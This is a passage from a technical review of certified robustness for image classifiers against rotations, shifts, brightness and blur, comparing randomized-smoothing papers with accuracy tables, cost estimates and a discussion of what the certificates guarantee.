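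The difference between rendered and real pictures could invalidate the guarantee for the version with pixel noise. If a rendered MetaRoom picture differed from a photograph by a typical 0.02 per pixel value, or 5 of 255 brightness levels, the total distance would be about 4.2. That is more than eight times the noise level of 0.5 and too large for any practical vote to tolerate. Learned generators of new views, like the one used for radar images, would avoid the need to build a scene model, but they have no error bound.

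Deterministic methods avoid the sampling error of smoothing, which the 2023 workshop paper *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* describes as unacceptable in safety-critical applications. So far, however, these methods cover much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a MetaRoom task on images 56 pixels wide, with ranges of about 0.01 mm and 0.00025°. Camera motion smoothing covers ranges ten thousand times wider, at 10 cm and 2.5°.

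The recent paper *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* needs no point cloud because it assumes a flat scene, where the camera's position alone determines where every pixel moves. The researchers applied the method to a network that recognises runways and found that the network was vulnerable to camera motion. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) instead uses a picture of a target whose shape is known to compute a set of positions that is certain to contain the camera. Noisier pictures give a larger set. The researchers tested this on real and synthetic images, but the method locates a camera and does not classify anything.

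Aircraft and robots also need guarantees on outputs other than labels. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images for autonomous landing. Under rotation and contrast changes, gradient attacks often found less harmful cases than random sampling did, as Engstrom and colleagues saw with classifiers. Theau and Ducoffe replaced the attacks with a global search based on Lipschitz bounds, which they describe as a step toward certification. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites both camera smoothing methods and guarantees the actions a robot may take when its camera view shifts, instead of a label.

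## How much of the guarantee survives on real images?

Making an image classifier certifiably robust to rotation greatly lowers its ordinary accuracy on photographs. When Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30°, an undefended network labelled 74.4% of the unrotated pictures correctly, and the smoothed classifier only 46.2%. The strongest attack they tried reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 37.8%, and its certified accuracy was 30.4%. Of the 44 percentage points between the undefended network's ordinary accuracy and the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, 28.2 are lost before any attack.

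Pixel noise probably explains more than half of that initial loss. TSS-DR classifies every picture under noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its benign accuracy was 55.6% at 0.25 and 32.2% at 1.0. The 2019 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which were built for pixel noise alone, were 11 to 12 points more accurate at those noise levels. Li and colleagues had also trained theirs on pictures rotated by up to 35° and randomly brightened. If the same gap holds at 0.5, noise accounts for roughly 17 of the 28 points, and the rest comes from the extra training, the masked corners and other differences between the experiments.

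Smoothing needs much less noise on small images and reduces accuracy much less. For the same rotations on CIFAR-10, benign accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.6%. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier was slightly more accurate than the undefended network (99.4% against 98.6%).

### When is the price worth paying?

Suppose that a share q of incoming pictures is under attack. Smoothing loses some accuracy on the others and gains some on the attacked ones, so it pays overall if

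q > loss / (loss + gain).

The table applies this formula to the ImageNet results of Li and colleagues. Compared with the undefended network, the loss is the drop in benign accuracy, and the gain is the rise in accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

| Attack | Loss, in points | Gain, in points | Share of attacked pictures at which smoothing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±40% | 2.2 | 68.4 | 3% |
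| Brightness ±40% | 2.2 | 52.0 | 4% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 1.8 | 23.0 | 7% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | 12.8 | 43.4 | 23% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 15.2 | 44.4 | 26% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.6 | 27.2 | 46% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 28.6 | 15.6 | 65% |
| Rotation ±30° | 28.2 | 0.8 | 97% |
| Scaling ±30% | 23.6 | −13.4 | never |

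Certifying against brightness changes barely lowers accuracy. For rotation alone, smoothing improves overall accuracy only if almost every picture is attacked, and the gain of 0.8 points is just four pictures out of 500. Against a simpler attacker who tried 100 random angles, the undefended network was more accurate than the smoothed one, at 40.0% versus 37.8%. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling does little harm to an undefended network. Combined attacks do far more damage, so smoothing improves overall accuracy even when a smaller share of pictures is attacked.

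The table overstates the undefended network's robustness, because its accuracy falls as the attacker makes more attempts. Under brightness changes, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 31.6% after ten random attempts per image to 19.6% after a hundred, while the smoothed classifier's fell only from 70.8% to 70.4%. Under shifts, the same increase in attempts lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 55.8% to 46.6% and the smoothed classifier's from 70.0% to 69.2%. The rotation certificate lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 28 points but guarantees about 30% accuracy under attack, while the undefended network has no guaranteed minimum.

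Voting without a proof is much faster. The vote over random angles that Fischer and colleagues tested took 5.4 seconds per ImageNet picture and was as accurate on rotated pictures as the network was on unrotated ones. That result is optimistic, and Fischer and colleagues' undefended network already handled rotation better than Li and colleagues' did. Still, the uncertified vote looks like the better choice for someone worried about crooked snapshots rather than an attacker.

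### What the mask and the blur remove

For rotation, TSS-DR and DistSPT use a circular mask that discards 21% of the image, because the largest circle inside a square covers π/4 of it. For an ImageNet image, that is about 10,800 of 50,176 pixels.

DistSPT's blur removes fine texture from the image. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used a Gaussian filter five pixels wide with a standard deviation of one pixel. It leaves black and white stripes one pixel wide with about 2% of their contrast, and stripes two pixels wide with 29%. The blur also removes most of the interpolation error, which is largely fine detail too.

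Fischer and colleagues measured the largest interpolation error with and without each step. An inner classifier can tolerate an error of at most about 2.

| Preprocessing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Mask only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |

On photographs, most of the reduction in error comes from the mask. On MNIST, the mask makes no difference to the error when the blur is applied, because the corners of a digit image are already black. IndivSPT still needs both steps on MNIST, since its guarantee must hold for any content that has rotated out of view. Without the blur, its certification rate on rotated digits drops to 11%.

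The effect on accuracy is less clear. Fischer and colleagues trained networks on masked and blurred images, then measured accuracy with and without each step. On ImageNet, accuracy was 38% with or without the mask, but blurring reduced it to 32%. They report 38% for the base classifier, the best of the four settings, but the certified system blurs every image, so 32% is the fairer baseline. On Restricted ImageNet, neither step changed accuracy by more than a percentage point.

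One CIFAR-10 network did much better with the mask than without it (56% against 34%), presumably because it had never seen an unmasked corner in training. Another fell from 75% to 70% with the mask. These tests measure how a network reacts to unfamiliar input, not how much useful information the corners hold. In a more direct test on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, a network trained with the mask classified 78 correctly, and one trained without it classified 74. The mask therefore seems to do little harm on CIFAR-10, though 100 pictures are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

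Masking complicates comparisons between smoothing and deterministic verifiers. When Fischer and colleagues added the mask to DeepG, the number of CIFAR-10 images it could verify fell from 65 to 32 out of 100, and retraining the network with the mask did not help. Smoothing needs the mask, so no single preprocessing is fair to both methods.

### A tilted camera does not produce a rotated file

The rotation formula resamples a finished picture once by bilinear interpolation. Li and colleagues first shrink and crop each ImageNet photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and the certificate covers rotations of that small picture. Someone who straightens or tilts a photograph on a phone rotates the large original, which the classifier's software then shrinks and crops. This order produces different pixel values, although the content inside the mask is the same.

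An image taken with a tilted camera departs further from the formula. The sensor records the scene already rotated, so the rotation involves no resampling. Lens blur, sensor noise and compression act on the rotated scene instead of rotating with it.

The certificate allows only very small differences of this kind. With noise of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy versions of each rotated copy, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of at most about 1.6, and the gaps between neighbouring copies use up part of it. A change with a norm of 1.6, spread evenly over the 118,000 pixel values inside the mask, shifts each value by 1.2 of the 255 brightness levels. A compression error of three levels per value is hard to see, but its norm is about 4. Li and colleagues allowed for an extra pixel change in some certificates, with a norm of 0.05, which is less than 0.04 of a level per value.

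A classifier may still handle a change that its proof doesn't cover. For example, if sensor noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of two brightness levels, then the vote, averaged over all the noise the sensor might produce, is the same as if the classifier had used noise of 0.50006 instead of 0.5. Compression and lens blur are not random in this way, but a classifier trained under such heavy noise will probably tolerate them too. Only a test on real photographs could show whether it does, and both groups got their rotation results from files that a program rotated.

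The certificate for shifts assumes that the program fills the empty border with a mirror image of the picture. At the largest certified shift, 100 pixels, the mirrored strip can take up 45% of the width. A camera that turned sideways would instead record whatever was actually there, perhaps a second animal, and the certificate does not cover that image. Brightness certificates do not account for the clipping that occurs in bright skies and deep shadows.

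### Fog, snow and wider ranges

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard test sets, give some idea of how the classifiers handle changes the formulas don't cover. They contain the usual test images after a program has applied about 20 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and frost. Li and colleagues tested the classifier they had trained for combined blur, shifts, brightness and contrast at the highest severity level. AugMix, the uncertified training method that GSmooth was also compared with, had the best published results on both sets at the time.

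| Classifier | CIFAR-10, undamaged | CIFAR-10-C | Certified, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, undamaged | ImageNet-C | Certified, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.6% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | – | 65.6% | 0.4% | – | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Smoothed | 77.6% | 67.4% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 21.9% | 32.8% |

The certified columns cover the four-part combination, not fog or snow. Smoothing was slightly more accurate than AugMix on the small images. On ImageNet it was less accurate than AugMix and only 3.6 points better than using no defense. Its accuracy there is well below its certified accuracy of 32.8%, so a certificate for mild blurs and shifts doesn't indicate how well a model will perform in heavy snow.

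Some of the corruptions that Li and colleagues call unforeseen, including changes in brightness and contrast and several blurs, resemble those used in training. The fog is also computer-generated, so even this test includes no photographs taken in bad weather.

An attacker may also go beyond the certified range. For brightness, Li and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 70.4% to 70.0% when the range grows from 40% to 50%. Their main results already give 70.0% for the 40% range, so one of the figures must be wrong. The drop is small either way because the wider range raises the required share of votes only from 84% to 89%.

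Certificates for shifts end much more abruptly. Sampling limits the certified shift to about 3.8 times the noise level, which is 76 pixels for noise of 20 pixels. At that noise level, no ImageNet picture received a certificate for shifts of 100 pixels, although benign accuracy was 70.0%. With noise of 30 pixels, half of the pictures were certified at 100 pixels, but none could be at 115. This cutoff occurs because the sample is too small to certify larger shifts, not because the classifier suddenly fails.

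### Time, sample size and rounding

Li and colleagues report that certifying an ImageNet image usually takes 200 to 2,000 seconds. Their detailed averages range from 45 seconds for brightness to almost an hour for the slowest combination of transformations. At these average rates, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on their single graphics processor would take 26 days for brightness and more than three and a half years for plain rotation.

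DistSPT moves some of the computation elsewhere. Computing a separate error bound for each ImageNet image took Fischer and colleagues 74 seconds on a server with 128 threads and almost 13 minutes on their ordinary machine. Training the network on six GPUs took about 2.5 hours per pass through the data, or more than nine days for all 90 passes.

This is why the test sets are small. With 500 pictures, a certified accuracy of 30.4% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are not represented. Comparisons between two classifiers on the same 500 pictures are somewhat more reliable than either figure alone, but a gap of one or two points between papers is not meaningful.

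Wrong certificates due to sampling error matter less, although Fischer and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 1% per picture, ten times the rate Li and colleagues allowed. Both rates hold only if the attacker cannot predict the random numbers. A system that starts from the same known seed for every picture lets an attacker search for an image that gets a wrong certificate with those particular draws.

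Rounding raises a subtler problem, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the proof assumes exact ones. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error over a whole ImageNet picture has a norm of about 0.00002, which is too small to matter by its size. But the proof requires the noisy copies of the original picture to overlap with those of the attacked picture, and after rounding, the last digits of a noisy value can depend on the pixel value it started from. A contrived base classifier could use those digits to recognise the attacked picture through any amount of noise, though nothing in training would lead a network to do this. To make the proof hold exactly, a designer could draw the noise in whole brightness levels, which leaves no such trace in 8-bit images but needs a slightly different theorem.

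### Cheaper certificates with a weaker promise

Systems that certify each incoming picture pay the full cost of certification every time. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce this cost by replacing most certificates with a quick check, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled pictures from the source that the system will face, and add noise to them.
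2. Count how often the check approves a picture whose prediction is not actually stable.
3. Raise the threshold until this share is low enough to stay below a chosen limit, say 5%, even after an attack of the stated size.

The third step uses the Gaussian theorem. With noise of 0.5 and an attack of norm 0.14, keeping false approvals under attack to 5% requires a false approval rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, on the noisy pictures. The method suits small radii, because for an attack of norm 1.0 the rate must be at most about 0.013%, and the designer would need about 7,500 pictures with no false approvals.

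On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 network runs each. The quick check passed 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. A combined version, which falls back on the full certificate when an image fails the quick check, reached 72% with 829 runs per image.

The saving is real, but the guarantee only limits the average rate of false approvals over many pictures, with no assurance about any one of them. The 5% is also a share of all pictures, not just the approved ones, so if the check approves 56%, up to one approved picture in eleven could have a prediction that an attacker has changed. The radius is tiny, since brightening an ImageNet picture by a single level is already a change with a norm of 1.5. The same method should work for a vote over random brightness shifts, where the Gaussian theorem applies to the shift, but Zargarbashi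 and colleagues obtained their ImageNet figures with pixel noise.

### Stronger networks and denoisers

Most recent gains in smoothing have come from better base classifiers, often with a diffusion model in front to remove the noise. The denoiser and the network together count as one base classifier, so the theorem still holds. But denoising in a single step leaves an error. If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̂, the network receives x + σ(ε − ε̂) instead of x. At σ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in ε̂ shifts a pixel by 13 brightness levels.

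*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the network to withstand this error. For each training image, the method searches for the noise that makes the denoised image most misleading to the network, then trains the network on that denoised image. The paper claims the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only for pixel changes measured in ℓ2 norm, not for rotation, blur or any other transformation.

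The gain should carry over to rotation at least in part, because TSS-DR also relies on pixel noise. In the closest measurement, from the camera experiments, a denoiser raised certified accuracy by about 17 points. A denoiser trained on upright, complete photographs might work less well on rotated copies with black corners. The denoiser would also have to run on every noisy version of every copy, which could make a 39-minute certificate much slower to compute.

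For brightness, contrast and shifts, there is no pixel noise to remove, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is already within about two percentage points of the undefended network's. The simplest improvement is therefore to use a more accurate network. The one behind these ImageNet figures has 74.4% accuracy, which was modest even in 2021.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

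Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even weaken security. An operator who believes a model has a guarantee may see no need for other protection. The certificate can also help an attacker, who can use the radius to rule out where not to search. They recommend that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates. They regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information the method gives an operator.

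The guarantee seems to help attackers less with transformations than with pixel changes. An attacker searching over 150,528 pixel values benefits from knowing how large a step to take. An attacker who can only choose an angle can try a hundred of them in a few seconds, so learning that the first 20° are safe saves little work.

Their central argument, that an adversarial example can have a certificate too, is correct but matters only for attacks beyond the certified size. Suppose the classifier is right about the original picture but wrong about the attacked one, which has a certified radius R under pixel noise. The original must be at least R away from the attacked picture, because everything closer gets the same wrong answer. An attacker limited to changes smaller than R therefore cannot produce such a picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues accordingly treat a certified prediction as safe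 to use, because any alteration within the certified size cannot have changed it.

The disagreement is therefore about whether anything keeps the attacker within the stated range. Cullen and colleagues accept that a prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to respect the limit. Sometimes the physical setup enforces that limit, as when a camera mount cannot tilt by more than 10°. Someone who uploads a file faces no such constraint and can rotate the picture by 31°, or edit its pixels instead.

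For rotated photographs, it is mostly impossible even to defend the certificate as permission, because TSS-DR provides only distributional certificates. Fischer and colleagues warned in 2020 that regulators in particular need to understand exactly which property a method certifies, because misconceptions could lead to models being legally deployed in safety-critical uses.
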